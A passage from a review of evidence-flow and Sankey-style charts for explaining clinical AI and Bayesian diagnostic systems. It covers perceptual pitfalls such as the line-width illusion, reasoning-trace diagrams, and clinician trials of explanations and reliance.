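The oldest of the main designs is a balance sheet, with no lines. In 1984 Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones used one to present the evidence for peptic ulcer, in work connected with GLADYS, a Glasgow system for patients with dyspepsia. It listed findings that supported an ulcer on one side and findings that contradicted it on the other, each with its weight in centibans. A clinician could check the addition. For independent findings, this is still the most direct way to show how a program reached its figure, because the entries are the numbers it added.

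Almond and colleagues drew the weights as a flow. As Šutovský describes their display, each link in a chain is a channel with a band inside it. The channel's width shows the weight that would be available if the doctor knew the previous variable's state for certain, and the band's width shows the weight that gets through. The band is blue where the evidence supports the next variable and red where the evidence counts against it.

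Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a portable scanner reports a leg-vein clot in 80% of patients who have one and 20% of those who don't. A report of a clot then gives 6.0 decibans of support for a leg clot. Leg clots are present in 50% of patients with a pulmonary embolism and 5% of those without, so knowing for certain that a patient has a leg clot would give 10 decibans of support for an embolism. The scanner reports a clot in 50% of patients with an embolism and 23% of those without, so its report gives only 3.4. The second channel would be 10 units wide, with a band of 3.4 inside it. A doctor could see from the gap that a better scan might be worth ordering, and the method includes a way to choose tests.

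This display works only if each finding has a single route to the diagnosis. The team's algorithm converted some more complicated networks to that form, but the clinician then sees a rearranged network.

Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, describe an IBM system that answered written medical exam questions. Before building it, they asked medical experts how they solved such questions, and many drew a graph that led from symptoms through likely causes to a conclusion. WatsonPaths builds a similar graph. It extracts the findings from the text, asks Watson subquestions (such as which disease causes a resting tremor), and adds the answers as new boxes. The width of a line shows the system's confidence that the two statements it connects are related, and its shade of grey shows how much belief passes along it in this case. The border of a box shows the system's degree of belief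 in the statement inside. The WatsonPaths graph is more informative in this respect than Eyes of Watson, which used one width for both weight and confidence.

The numbers, however, are probabilities rather than weights of evidence. By default, a strength of 0.8 on the line from "resting tremor" to "Parkinson's disease" means that the tremor has a 0.8 probability of giving an independent reason to believe in the disease. If difficulty in walking gives another reason with a strength of 0.4, the system calculates the chance that at least one of them holds: 1 − (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.88. The next link, with a strength of 0.9, then passes on 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.792. Order matters here too, because difficulty in walking adds 40 percentage points if it is counted first but only 8 if it is counted after the tremor. Evidence against a statement needs a separate kind of line, because under this rule an ordinary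 line can only raise belief.

Lally and colleagues admit that the rule isn't always right, and give the example of fever and Lyme disease. Fever is a well-documented finding in Lyme disease, so Watson may return the link with high confidence. But fever has many causes and is a poor reason to believe that a particular patient has Lyme disease. A likelihood ratio would show this because it accounts for how common fever is in people without Lyme disease. A WatsonPaths graph could instead draw a thick line between the two, even though the evidence is weak. WatsonPaths ranked the right answer first in 48% of 500 test questions, compared with 42% for Watson alone, so a graph would have accompanied a wrong answer slightly more often than a right one.

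The fourth design addresses the problem that a machine-learning model's inputs may mean little to a doctor. In *VBridge*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with six clinicians at a children's hospital on a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. One of its inputs was the trend of the pulse during the operation, a single number calculated from a long series of readings. A doctor who learns that this number raised the predicted risk cannot easily say whether she agrees.

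VBridge calculates SHAP values and shows them as horizontal bars, red for inputs that raise the risk and blue for those that lower it. These colours are almost the reverse of those used by Almond and colleagues, whose blue means support for the positive state, so a clinician who moved between the two would have to relearn them. VBridge also groups the bars, and each group's bar shows the sum of its members' contributions. Grouping helps when inputs overlap. In the embolism example, a single bar for "calf" would be 8.6 decibans long however the software divided the credit between swelling and tenderness.

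From a bar, the doctor can open the patient's original readings, where the software highlights the periods that most affected the input. To find them, it replaces one short stretch at a time with a smooth line and recalculates the input. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on the input rather than on the prediction because deleting a few readings out of thousands hardly changes the prediction. A highlighted stretch of pulse readings therefore shows where the trend came from and affects the predicted risk only through the trend. The doctor can also set an abnormal value to the edge of the reference range and see how the prediction changes, a test she can understand without knowing about Shapley values.

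Those reference ranges may be too narrow. The paper defines them as the 95% confidence interval for the average among low-risk patients. Such an interval shows how precisely the average is known, so it shrinks as the number of patients grows. If the software applies this definition literally, many ordinary values will carry a warning arrow.

### Where the Sankey form fits badly

A Sankey chart works best with things that can be counted. Sen, Ribeiro and colleagues (2017), in *Portinari*, used one for cervical cancer screening in Norway, with records of about 900,000 women. The width of a band is the number of women who went from one examination to the next. If a band of women with normal results splits in two, the parts show how many women had each kind of examination next. Each woman is in one band at a time, and a band narrows when some women go elsewhere or have no further examination.

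Unlike the flow in a Sankey chart, a finding's weight is not a fixed total divided among the diagnoses. A finding can strongly support two diagnoses at once, and adding a third need not reduce its weight for the first two. If there are only two candidates and one of them must be true, a finding's weight for one equals its weight against the other, so 7.8 decibans towards embolism are also 7.8 decibans away from the alternative. In the leg scan example, 6.0 decibans enter the intermediate step and 3.4 leave it. The other 2.6 do not flow anywhere else, though a viewer used to Sankey charts might look for a branch that carries them.

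Negative weights are also difficult to draw, because a line can't have a negative width. Designers can mark them with colour, as Almond and colleagues did, but the opposing lines still add to the total width at the diagnosis. In the first version of the embolism example, with independent findings, the three lines had a total width of 15.6 units but a net effect of only 9.5. A single finding worth 9.5 decibans would have led to the same 50% probability with a line only 9.5 units wide. If a chart shows several diagnoses, the one with the widest bundle of lines may simply have the most contradictory evidence.

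The starting probability usually has no line either. The same three independent findings that take a patient from 10% to 50% would take another from 0.1% to only 0.9%, and the lines would be identical. A designer could draw the starting odds as a line too. For the patient who starts at 10%, it would point away from embolism and be 9.5 units wide, wider than any of the others. A balance sheet can include the starting odds as one more entry, just as it can include negative numbers.

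Interaction between findings is harder to fix, and it affects tables as much as charts. In an example from Henrion and Druzdzel's *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (1990), a man starts sneezing in a stranger's house, and the cause could be a cold or an allergy to cats. The chance of a cold is about 52%. He then notices small paw prints, which suggest a cat and therefore an allergy, and the chance of a cold falls to 27%. When he hears a small dog barking in the next room, the dog accounts for the paw prints, and the chance of a cold rises to 45%.

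The barking adds about 3.5 decibans of evidence for a cold, though dogs have nothing to do with colds. Without the paw prints, it would add none. If a chart showed a line of the correct width from the barking to the cold, most people would think the software had made a mistake.

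## How accurately people read flow charts and reasoning diagrams

Even if the software draws every line at the correct width, the doctor has to judge those widths by eye, and people judge some visual quantities better than others. In 1984 Cleveland and McGill compared how well people read bar charts, pie charts and scatter plots. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, a later study of the same question, summarises their result as smaller errors for position and length than for angle. Its own results separate accuracy from noticeability. People estimated lengths very accurately, but lengths stood out only moderately at a glance. Areas were the easiest to notice, although people estimated them poorly. (Part of that advantage may come from other cues in the test images.)

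People may read the width of a line in an evidence-flow chart less accurately than the length of a bar in a bar chart. Both are lengths, but the bars stand on the same baseline, whereas the lines start at different heights and run at different angles. A long line of medium width can also cover more of the screen than a short, thick one, so a doctor who only glances at the chart might notice the long line first, even though the thick one represents more evidence.

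### How slope changes apparent width

Software can measure the width of a sloping band vertically or across its path. Sankey charts that run from left to right often fix the vertical width, so that the bands stack neatly at both ends. A band of vertical width h that covers a horizontal distance d has an area of h × d, however steeply it slopes. At an angle α to the horizontal, though, its length is d / cos α, so a steeper band is longer and has to be thinner:

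thickness across the path = (h × d) ÷ (d / cos α) = h × cos α

A horizontal band is as thick as its vertical width. A band with the same vertical width is about 71% as thick if it slopes at 45 degrees, and half as thick at 60 degrees.

People tend to judge a band's thickness at right angles to its path, so a steep band looks narrower than it should, an effect researchers call the line-width illusion. Suppose a chart for the patient with a suspected embolism uses one millimetre of vertical width per deciban and treats her findings as independent. The swollen calf gets 7.8 millimetres and the tender calf 4.8. If the line from the swelling slopes at 60 degrees and the line from the tenderness is level, their thicknesses across the path are 3.9 and 4.8 millimetres, and the weaker finding looks stronger. If the doctor then stretches the window to twice its width, the steep line flattens to about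 41 degrees and thickens to 5.9 millimetres, so the swelling looks stronger.

Hofmann and Vendettuoli (2013), in *Common Angle Plots as Perception-True Visualizations of Categorical Associations*, measured how far the illusion misleads people. They used parallel sets, which are closely related to Sankey charts and use the width of a band to show a number of people or things. One chart connected the classes on the *Titanic* to survival, and participants ranked the four classes, including the crew, by number of survivors. Only 1 of 16 got it right. Six gave the exact order the illusion predicts, with the crew last, although the crew had more survivors (212) than any passenger class. To rank the crew below second class, which had 118 survivors, they must have seen the crew's band as at least 44% narrower than it was. On a second chart, about genes, 7% of participants ordered the bands correctly.

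The participants were students and staff at Iowa State University, in statistics, bioinformatics and human-computer interaction, who presumably read more charts than most people do. They could generally read parallel sets, too. On an easier question about the *Titanic*, which Hofmann and Vendettuoli chose because the illusion should not affect it, 69% of answers from parallel sets were correct, not significantly different from the other designs.

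Hammock plots try to remedy this by fixing each band's thickness across its path instead of its vertical width. With one of these plots, 7 of 17 people ordered the *Titanic* classes correctly, but six others made the opposite mistake. They apparently judged the bands along the direction of the bars at each end, where the correction had made sloping bands too wide. The best results came from a new design, the common-angle plot, in which every band bends so that part of it runs at the same angle as part of every other. With this design, 12 of 18 people got the order right. Of the 32 people who compared it with one of the other designs, 23 preferred it, and the only consistent complaint was that people would rather have straight lines.

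Designers with other aims may deliberately draw steeper lines thinner. *Slope-Dependent Rendering of Parallel Coordinates to Reduce Density Distortion and Ghost Clusters* (2019) concerns charts with many thin lines, where steep lines use more ink and can make clusters appear that aren't in the data. It proposes thinning each line by the cosine of its angle. This makes sense for seeing overall patterns, but on an evidence-flow chart it would reproduce the line-width illusion exactly.

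Readers may also misjudge the width of curved bands, which are common in Sankey charts. *Signs of the Sine Illusion* describes how vertical lines of equal length, placed along an invisible wave, look longer at the peaks and troughs than on the steep parts. The effect also occurs with other curves. A band that starts out horizontal at a finding, drops steeply and levels off at a diagnosis could therefore look narrower in the middle, as if some of the evidence had been lost.

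People underestimate the gap between two rising lines in a line chart. *Gridlines Mitigate Sine Illusion in Line Charts* (Knittel, Awuah and colleagues, 2024) found that aligned gridlines helped more than offset gridlines or dotted lines. An evidence-flow chart has no obvious place for gridlines, but a designer can print the weight beside each line. In Eyes of Watson, users had to hover over a line to see its weight. Hofmann and Vendettuoli warn that such a number does not make up for a distorted drawing, because when the number does not match the drawing, the reader has to decide which to believe.

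### Sankey charts compared with other displays

Comparisons of whole displays have been more favorable to the Sankey chart, but they mostly measure effort and opinion. In *Tables or Sankey Diagrams*, Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026) compared an interactive Sankey chart with spreadsheets for engineers who set the parameters of a simulation. They report 51% lower scores for mental effort and 56% fewer steps with the chart. The effort scores came from three specialists, in user experience, simulation and software development, who rated how hard each task would be for a typical engineer. The specialists worked from a recording of one engineer, so the study did not measure how accurately a group of users read the widths of the chart's bands.

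The spreadsheets were also a weak comparison for judging charts that explain clinical AI. To change one formula, the user had to open four sheets in turn and check the same entry in each, while the Sankey chart showed the connections on one screen. A clinician could see the weights of eight findings in one short table. The result supports using a chart to show links that would otherwise be scattered, but it is little evidence of whether a doctor reads 7.8 more accurately from a band than from a printed number.

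In *An InfoVis Tool for Interactive Component-Based Evaluation* (2019), nine people with experience of search engines and their evaluation used a Sankey tool and another visual system for the same three tasks. They rated the Sankey tool as more intuitive and slightly better on clarity and effectiveness.

*Bayesian Modelling of Alluvial Diagram Complexity* (2021) tested how well people use alluvial diagrams, a type of Sankey chart that shows how members of one set of groups are distributed over another. The researchers generated diagrams of varying complexity and recruited participants online. In one study, participants carried out four analysis tasks, and in the other they judged which of two diagrams was more complex. The relative importance of a diagram's features differed between how hard it was to use and how complex it looked. A hospital that asks its doctors whether a chart looks simple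 enough may therefore miss what makes them misread it.

### Reading a number and knowing what it means

A doctor who reads every width correctly still needs to know what quantity the widths represent. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tested this kind of understanding with bar charts and text instead of flow charts. They used QCancer, software that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and participants read about invented patients whose symptoms might indicate stomach or gullet cancer. The final samples were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

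The researchers compared bar charts of SHAP values with two presentations of occlusion, a simpler method that removes one finding at a time, here by resetting it to a healthy patient's value. Participants saw occlusion results either as a bar chart or as sentences, such as a statement that difficulty swallowing had raised the risk by 30.793%. Each person saw SHAP charts for two patients and one of the occlusion formats for two others. The team did not include a written version of SHAP because they could not find a fair way to put it into simple sentences.

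Participants first named the most important feature for each patient, and 72% of the public and 86% of the students got at least three out of four right. They were then asked, on a separate page, to choose the correct definition of the percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They had just seen a description of the percentages next to the explanation. In the table, the percentages for this test are converted from the odds that Rago and colleagues estimated.

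| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right definition, SHAP | about 32% | about 24% |
| Chose the right definition, occlusion | about 24% | about 39% |
| Felt understanding, SHAP chart (0–10) | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Felt understanding, occlusion chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Felt understanding, occlusion text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Only the students' result for occlusion was reliably better than guessing. Yet people rated their understanding above the middle of the scale for every explanation. Both groups also felt they understood the occlusion text better than the SHAP chart, though there was no evidence that they were better at recognising what occlusion meant. Rago and colleagues concede that the definitions may have been too hard to tell apart, so the scores may understate what people knew. Someone can also use a ranking sensibly without being able to define the units.

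But one of the wrong definitions, that a percentage is the feature's share of the predicted risk, matters for flow charts. One of the invented patients, a 65-year-old heavy smoker, has a predicted risk of 31.9%. Her six occlusion figures add up to about 108 percentage points because the features reinforce one another, so resetting any one of the strongest removes most of the risk. If a designer drew these figures as bands running into a box for the total risk, the bands together would be more than three times as wide as the box. Readers used to Sankey charts would be especially likely to choose that definition.

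### Diagrams of written reasoning

Large language models can produce a reasoning trace, a text that works through a problem before giving the answer. The trace is a written chain of evidence and is often very long. Two recent systems turn it into a diagram, but neither diagram shows evidence weights as line widths.

Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *RETRACE*, rejected Sankey charts because reasoning traces rarely split into separate paths. They also tried a diagram of boxes and links on four experts, but dropped it because the crossing links had no advantage over a plain reading order. The finished system, ReTrace, uses a second language model to divide the trace into phases, such as exploring a solution and checking it, and summarise each. One layout shows the phases as large blocks that open when clicked. The other puts them on a timeline, where a longer section means more steps.

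Eighteen people at a university, 11 of them from computer science and engineering, used two layouts of the model's trace, blocks and a timeline, as well as the raw text. They had a different problem for each format (an arithmetic word problem, a logic puzzle and a question about a historical passage). They summarized the model's strategy better with the layouts (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, against 1.0 with the raw text). When they estimated how much of the trace the model had spent checking its work, the median error fell from 14.6 percentage points with the raw text to 0.3 with the layouts. Both layouts displayed that share, however, so this result mainly shows that people could find the number on the screen. Asked to find the step where the model became confident, 13 of the 18 were right with the blocks, 11 with the raw text and 8 with the timeline.

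People rated the timeline significantly easier to use than the raw text, and the blocks significantly less work, but neither layout made them significantly faster. Seventeen of the 18 participants preferred one of the layouts to the raw text. The layouts did not help participants judge whether the model's answer was correct, which is the question closest to a clinician's problem. They judged it correctly in 17 of 18 cases with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy to check without the trace, so there was almost no room for improvement. Felder and colleagues asked people to point out redundant steps but did not score whether people could find a faulty one.

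*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool designed for that task. It automatically checks each step of a reasoning trace, against web sources and with a logic program, and marks suspected errors in red. Lines connect each step to the steps it depends on, so a user can work back from a wrong answer to its source. In a 97-step calculation, one mathematics student followed the red path back from the answer and found that the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

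Sixteen people recruited at a university, in fields from finance to ocean engineering, worked through two reasoning traces. They had to judge whether the reasoning was wrong, find the error and explain it. Chen and colleagues report the participants' ratings and comments but not how many succeeded, and no group did the same tasks with plain text. On a seven-point scale, participants gave the system 6.25 for locating errors. They were less satisfied with how clearly it showed errors spreading from step to step (5.44). One complained that when many lines crossed, it was "impossible to tell which node connects to which". The same could happen on an evidence-flow chart with 20 findings and five diagnoses.

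The red marks were often wrong. In a separate test on 13 traces, the checker caught about 80% of the faulty steps, but only about 31% of the steps it marked were faulty. Chen and colleagues chose this balance deliberately, since a missed error would force the user to search the whole trace. Users therefore have to reject most of the red marks, and a high rating for locating errors does not show that they did. A common cause of false marks was an early misjudgement that led the checker to mark many later steps as faulty too. An evidence-flow chart has a similar weakness if the software misreads a scan and draws lines from the false finding to several diagnoses.

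### What carries over to a clinician at work

The line-width illusion is probably the finding that applies best to doctors, because it depends on the geometry of the drawing and on ordinary eyesight, and medical training gives no obvious protection against it. How much it would mislead them is harder to predict. The *Titanic* chart had unusually awkward slopes, and an evidence-flow chart may have gentler ones, or weights so different that no slope could change which looks larger. Doctors can also draw on their medical knowledge. If a chart seems to show a tender calf counting for more than a swollen one, some will find that odd and check the number. The results on definitions are less certain to apply because they come from medical students, not experienced clinicians, but they give no reason to assume that doctors will know what a width stands for.

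The gains from ReTrace were measured in conditions further from clinical work. Its participants had a tutorial just beforehand, no time limit and about an hour for the session, and nothing depended on their answers. ReasonDiag's users had a guided tour and then time to explore on their own. A doctor in an emergency department might have ten seconds to read the chart and might not have seen an explanation of it for months. The ReTrace layouts did not save a significant amount of time even under the study's easier conditions, so there is little reason to expect a diagram to help someone in a hurry. A hurried doctor would also be more likely to go by whatever stands out, and the most noticeable line may be a long one that covers a large area.

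Training could solve part of the problem. Hofmann and Vendettuoli did not require any because they wanted to know how people read the charts intuitively. They offered an optional tutorial, but 20 people who went to it never returned to the survey, so optional training may not work well for busy staff. A short course could teach doctors what the weights mean and when to look at the printed numbers. It probably would not stop steep lines from looking thin, since knowing about an optical illusion rarely makes it disappear.

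A hospital could test most of this cheaply before it tested trust. It could show clinicians a chart for ten seconds and ask which finding counted most towards the first diagnosis, then repeat the test with the same weights in a table. The test would need to include some charts in which the strongest finding has the steepest line, and some clinicians who were trained several months earlier.

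## Trials that gave clinicians the chain of evidence

Two trials come close to testing whether evidence-flow charts lead clinicians to better decisions. In both, clinicians got a program's advice on every case and, on half of the cases, an explanation of how the findings led to it. *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) tested INSITE, which measures a finding's effect by removing it and recalculating. Kyrimi and colleagues tested their own faster version of the method. Neither trial used a Sankey chart. INSITE drew graphs and gave further detail as text in a separate window, while Kyrimi and colleagues used only words.

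### How the trials worked

The INSITE trial tested explanations of computer advice about emergencies during surgery. The advice came from ALARM, a Bayesian network of 37 variables that calculates the probability of several emergencies from operating-theatre monitor readings. Six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students each worked through ten written cases, each with a short history and nine monitor readings. For each case, participants first wrote down the diagnoses they were considering, their reasons, and what they would do next. They then used the computer for as long as they liked and answered the same questions again. In half of each participant's cases, the computer gave only ALARM's probabilities. In the other half, participants could also use INSITE to see which findings supported or contradicted a result and through which intermediate steps they affected it.

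Suermondt and Cooper used a crossover design, in which every participant diagnosed some cases with explanations and some without. With only thirteen participants, one or two unusually good residents could have decided the result if each person had worked under only one condition. Participants would remember a case they had already diagnosed, so the researchers paired the cases by difficulty and split each pair at random between two sets. One group had explanations for the first set, and the other group had them for the second. The researchers also randomized which condition each person started with, so that practice or tiredness would not favour either one.

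Kyrimi and colleagues followed nearly the same plan with 16 clinicians and 10 real trauma cases. The clinicians judged whether each patient would develop coagulopathy, first alone and then with the model's prediction. The explanation had three levels. The first listed the important findings for and against, the second named the intermediate variables, and the third described how each finding bore on those variables.

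### Diagnoses, confidence and trust

Suermondt and Cooper counted "subject-cases", meaning one person's work on one case. Each condition had 65, though a few ratings are missing.

| Number of subject-cases | Advice only | Advice with INSITE |
|---|---|---|
| New wrong diagnosis added | 7 | 1 |
| Wrong share of the diagnoses shrank | 13 | 16 |
| Confidence rose, as judged by an anaesthetist | 19 | 31 |
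| Confidence fell, as judged by an anaesthetist | 10 | 4 |
| Advice rated better than "somewhat helpful" | 35 | 31 |
| Model rated too simple | 14 | 24 |
| Presentation rated better than "clear" | 0 | 8 |
| Presentation rated worse than "clear" | 20 | 21 |

The explanations mainly stopped people from adding wrong diagnoses after they had seen the computer's output (p = 0.03). They did little to remove wrong diagnoses already on the list. Correct advice could still lead people to add a wrong diagnosis because ALARM gave probabilities for several emergencies. Suermondt and Cooper suggest that people found changes in those probabilities more believable once they could see the reasons.

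The result for confidence depends on how it was measured. An anaesthetist who had not worked on either program compared each participant's planned actions before and after, and judged informally whether the participant had become more confident. By that measure, the difference between cases with and without explanations is just significant (p = 0.0499, calculated from the counts). Participants also chose among four options themselves, from continuing to monitor the patient to treating the problem. Their choices showed increased confidence in 24 subject-cases with explanations and 20 without, which is not a significant difference. Both measures concern participants' confidence in their own plans, not their trust in ALARM.

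Participants rated the presentation better than "clear" eight times with explanations and never without them (p = 0.01 for the ratings as a whole). But about as many ratings were worse than "clear" with explanations as without, so the explanations seem to have pleased some people without helping those who were confused. Participants also judged ALARM's model too simple more often when they could see its reasoning. This would be useful, because a doctor who sees what a model leaves out has a reason to check its advice. However, the p-value for this difference is 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05, although Suermondt and Cooper call it statistically significant.

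Kyrimi and colleagues asked clinicians to rate their trust on a seven-point scale and found no significant increase with the explanation (p = 0.82). Clinicians also did not find the prediction significantly more useful with the explanation, either for confirming their assessment (p = 0.36) or revising it (p = 0.81). Their planned actions were the same before and after they saw the computer's output.

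The explanation may have changed how likely clinicians thought coagulopathy was. For patients who had it, they gave higher assessments with the explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.048). For patients who did not have it, assessments did not show the hoped-for fall (p = 0.98). Kyrimi and colleagues looked for a rise in the first group and a fall in the second, but they do not report whether the tests were one-sided. If they were, 0.98 would mean that the explanation raised assessments for patients without coagulopathy too. One clinician did comment that the weighting leaned towards a higher chance of coagulopathy. If the tests were two-sided, 0.98 means that there was almost no difference.

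Only one of the five comparisons between the two conditions was significant (p = 0.048). If explanations had no effect, five independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

### Agreement with the clinicians' own reasons

Kyrimi and colleagues also checked whether the explanation included the findings that clinicians had named as important before seeing any advice. In 71% of responses, it included at least half of these findings. The team took this as a sign that the explanation resembled clinical reasoning, because 71% is significantly more than 50%.

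But 50% is too low a standard. The program keeps adding findings until it has listed at least half of those available, and the researchers did not penalise it for listing findings that the clinician had not named. If a clinician names four findings and the program includes each with a probability of one half, at least two of the four will be on the list about 69% of the time. The figure varies with the number of findings a clinician names, and a real program does not choose at random, but 71% is so close to what chance could produce that it is only weak evidence that the two kinds of reasoning match.

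The clinicians' comments are more helpful to a designer. About 65% of ratings of the explanation were on the clear side of the scale, and clinicians liked the short first level. They found the third level too wordy, and one did not understand the phrase "partially support". Another asked why blood in the chest was labelled very important on the first level but only partially supporting on the third. A third clinician wondered whether a lactate of 4.5 counted against coagulopathy while 4.6 would count for it. Kyrimi and colleagues concluded that clinicians might prefer a more graphical version.

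Grando and colleagues (2013) studied a system that explained unusual responses to treatment. In some situations, the clinicians in their study preferred text to graphics, and fewer explanations to more, according to *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025).

### Thirteen people and 130 results

The 130 subject-cases in the INSITE trial came from only 13 people, but the tests treated them as 130 independent observations. The crossover partly addresses this problem, because a student who always lists too many diagnoses does so with and without explanations, and her habit affects both columns of the table.

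The design does not help if people respond to explanations differently. Two participants who were easily confused by bare probabilities could have made all seven wrong additions in the advice-only condition. The result would then reflect only those two people, and a trial with 13 others might find no effect. Suermondt and Cooper don't give results for each person, but they report that the proportion of wrong diagnoses increased in six advice-only subject-cases, three from students and three from residents, so these increases came from at least two people.

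The strength of the evidence depends on how many people made the eight wrong additions. If eight different people made them, seven did better with explanations and one did worse, and a two-sided test that counts people gives p = 0.07. If two people made the seven additions without explanations and a third made the one with them, only two people did better with explanations and one did worse, which is no evidence that explanations helped.

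The published p-value also matches a one-sided test, which does not test for harm from explanations. A two-sided test on the same counts gives a less favourable 0.06. The drop from seven to one is still encouraging for what Suermondt and Cooper describe as a pilot study, but the study needs repeating with many more people.

### Why right advice is not enough

Both teams used only cases that the computer got right. Suermondt and Cooper checked that ALARM ranked the correct diagnosis first in all ten of their cases, and a group of clinicians selected the trauma cases in the same way for Kyrimi and colleagues. Suermondt and Cooper did this to avoid misleading participants and to be able to credit any extra improvement to the explanations. They acknowledge that improvement in their trial therefore means "enhanced agreement with the computer program's conclusions".

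An explanation can increase agreement just by being persuasive. Suppose clinicians without explanations follow 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. One explanation persuades them to follow more advice of both kinds, raising the figures to 90% and 70%. Another helps them see where the computer has gone wrong, so they follow 90% of right advice and only 40% of wrong advice. In a trial with no wrong advice, both explanations would raise agreement from 80% to 90%, so a hospital could not tell from the results which one to buy.

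Such trials can show whether explanations reduce under-reliance, which matters if clinicians often reject good advice, but they can't measure over-reliance or calibrated trust. The INSITE result may be an example of reduced under-reliance. In the trauma cases, though, the explanation had little chance to reduce it, because the predictions almost always matched what the clinicians expected. The clinicians were also very experienced, and much of the early care of a trauma patient is standard whatever the predicted risk. Kyrimi and colleagues offer all three as possible reasons why trust and actions did not change.

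The first question Suermondt and Cooper left for future work was whether explanations of misleading conclusions create false confidence or help users reject them. Testing this requires no new technology. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for time-critical medical events, assigned 306 decisions to displays with a correct recommendation and 102 to displays with an incorrect one.

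Researchers still sometimes ask how persuasive an explanation is. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* asks which display of a Bayesian network's results is "most convincing" to clinicians, such as an interactive graph or a display of contributing factors. The most convincing display would do best in a trial where the network's advice was always right, but it could be the most dangerous when the network is wrong.

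### Later studies with clinicians

More recent clinical studies have mostly asked clinicians for opinions. Liedeker and colleagues asked eight physicians to rate written arguments that explained the output of a 36-variable Bayesian network. The arguments were about patients who had briefly lost consciousness, and the cause could have been an epileptic seizure, a faint or a psychogenic seizure. One kind of argument named two findings that supported the diagnosis. Another described what would have to differ for each alternative diagnosis to be more likely, and a third gave reasons for ruling the alternatives out.

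The physicians found the argument based on two supporting findings easiest to understand and most plausible. They gave low scores to arguments that ruled out alternatives, even though they often used such arguments to explain their own diagnoses. Most would not use any of the three kinds of argument to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews afterwards, they said nobody had told them how reliable the explanations were or how uncertain the prediction was.

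Every physician saw all three explanations for each of the ten cases, so the study had no comparison group without explanations. The arguments also had little room to help, because all eight physicians had already chosen the correct diagnosis in eight of the ten cases. The plausibility ratings may also be inflated. If the attribution method picked a finding that medical experts had not marked as relevant to the diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a less influential one that the experts had marked. These replacements make an explanation look more sensible to physicians but keep them from noticing that the model relied on something strange.

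*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) describes ACTMED, a system that chooses diagnostic tests one at a time and updates its estimate of the patient's risk as it goes. Clinicians judged its choices and the resulting changes in risk reasonable in 94.5% of cases. They praised the step-by-step process for giving them confidence in the system's reasoning, and several said it resembled their own. They also pointed out where practice differs, for instance when a protocol prescribes a particular test. Their praise is evidence that clinicians like to see a chain of steps, and the 94.5% reflects how they rated the system's choices. Neither shows whether clinicians would notice an unreasonable step under normal working conditions.

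### Evidence for every possible answer

The best experiment on weights of evidence included wrong predictions, but it tested members of the public on house prices. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that the AI was right about six and wrong about six. For each house, the software calculated how strongly six features, such as age and location, counted for or against a price.

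One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the prediction, so they didn't know which price the evidence referred to. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. Since two of the groups had no prediction to follow, Le and colleagues measured how often people's answers matched the AI's.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, price hidden | Evidence for all prices, no prediction |
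|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 8.3 | 4.5 | 22.3 |

People who saw the evidence for every price were much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They also estimated how likely each price was more accurately, and took no longer. In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their answers in writing, and those with evidence for all prices referred to it more often than the others did. Some noticed that two prices had similar support and appropriately said they were unsure.

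When the prediction was hidden, people also missed more of the right ones. Whether hiding it is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. Half of the predictions in this experiment were wrong, and showing evidence for all prices led to fewer errors of reliance in total. If the percentages stayed the same with a better AI, showing the prediction would lead to fewer errors once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. The percentages might well change, though, since people who see an AI make fewer mistakes may treat it differently.

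The experiment has two other limits as a guide to evidence-flow charts. These charts usually show the evidence for all the candidate diagnoses and mark the system's top-ranked one, but none of the three groups had that combination. No group was given a prediction without evidence either, so the results can't show what the evidence added to a bare recommendation.

Showing people the evidence for every option can also mislead them. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Le and colleagues call this "deceptive evidence". An evidence-flow chart would have the same problem if the thickest lines all led to the wrong diagnosis.

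*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) has since extended the approach to medical images, with a tool that shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses. Clinicians might use it better than the public used the house-price display, because they know more about the subject and can discount an irrelevant feature. That knowledge might also lead them to pay less attention to the tool.

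Clinicians would probably need some teaching before they could use the weights of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes a study in which ten machine-learning practitioners worked with bar charts of these weights. Even they rated their familiarity with the concept at only 0.9 out of 7 on average, and the researchers gave them a tutorial of about 40 minutes. But a little training can be effective. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, members of the public who had a Bayesian network tool and a little training solved complicated probability problems better than a control group. They used the network for their own reasoning, however, which is a different task from checking a computer's.

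### A language model in place of users

Some newer systems take the chain of evidence from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links, such as one between a symptom and a disease. For each candidate disease, *DiagLink* (2026) gives physicians evidence that includes the shortest paths in such a graph connecting the patient's symptoms. *Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar display for traditional Chinese medicine. Lines join the patient's symptoms to possible syndromes, and the display changes as the patient answers questions.

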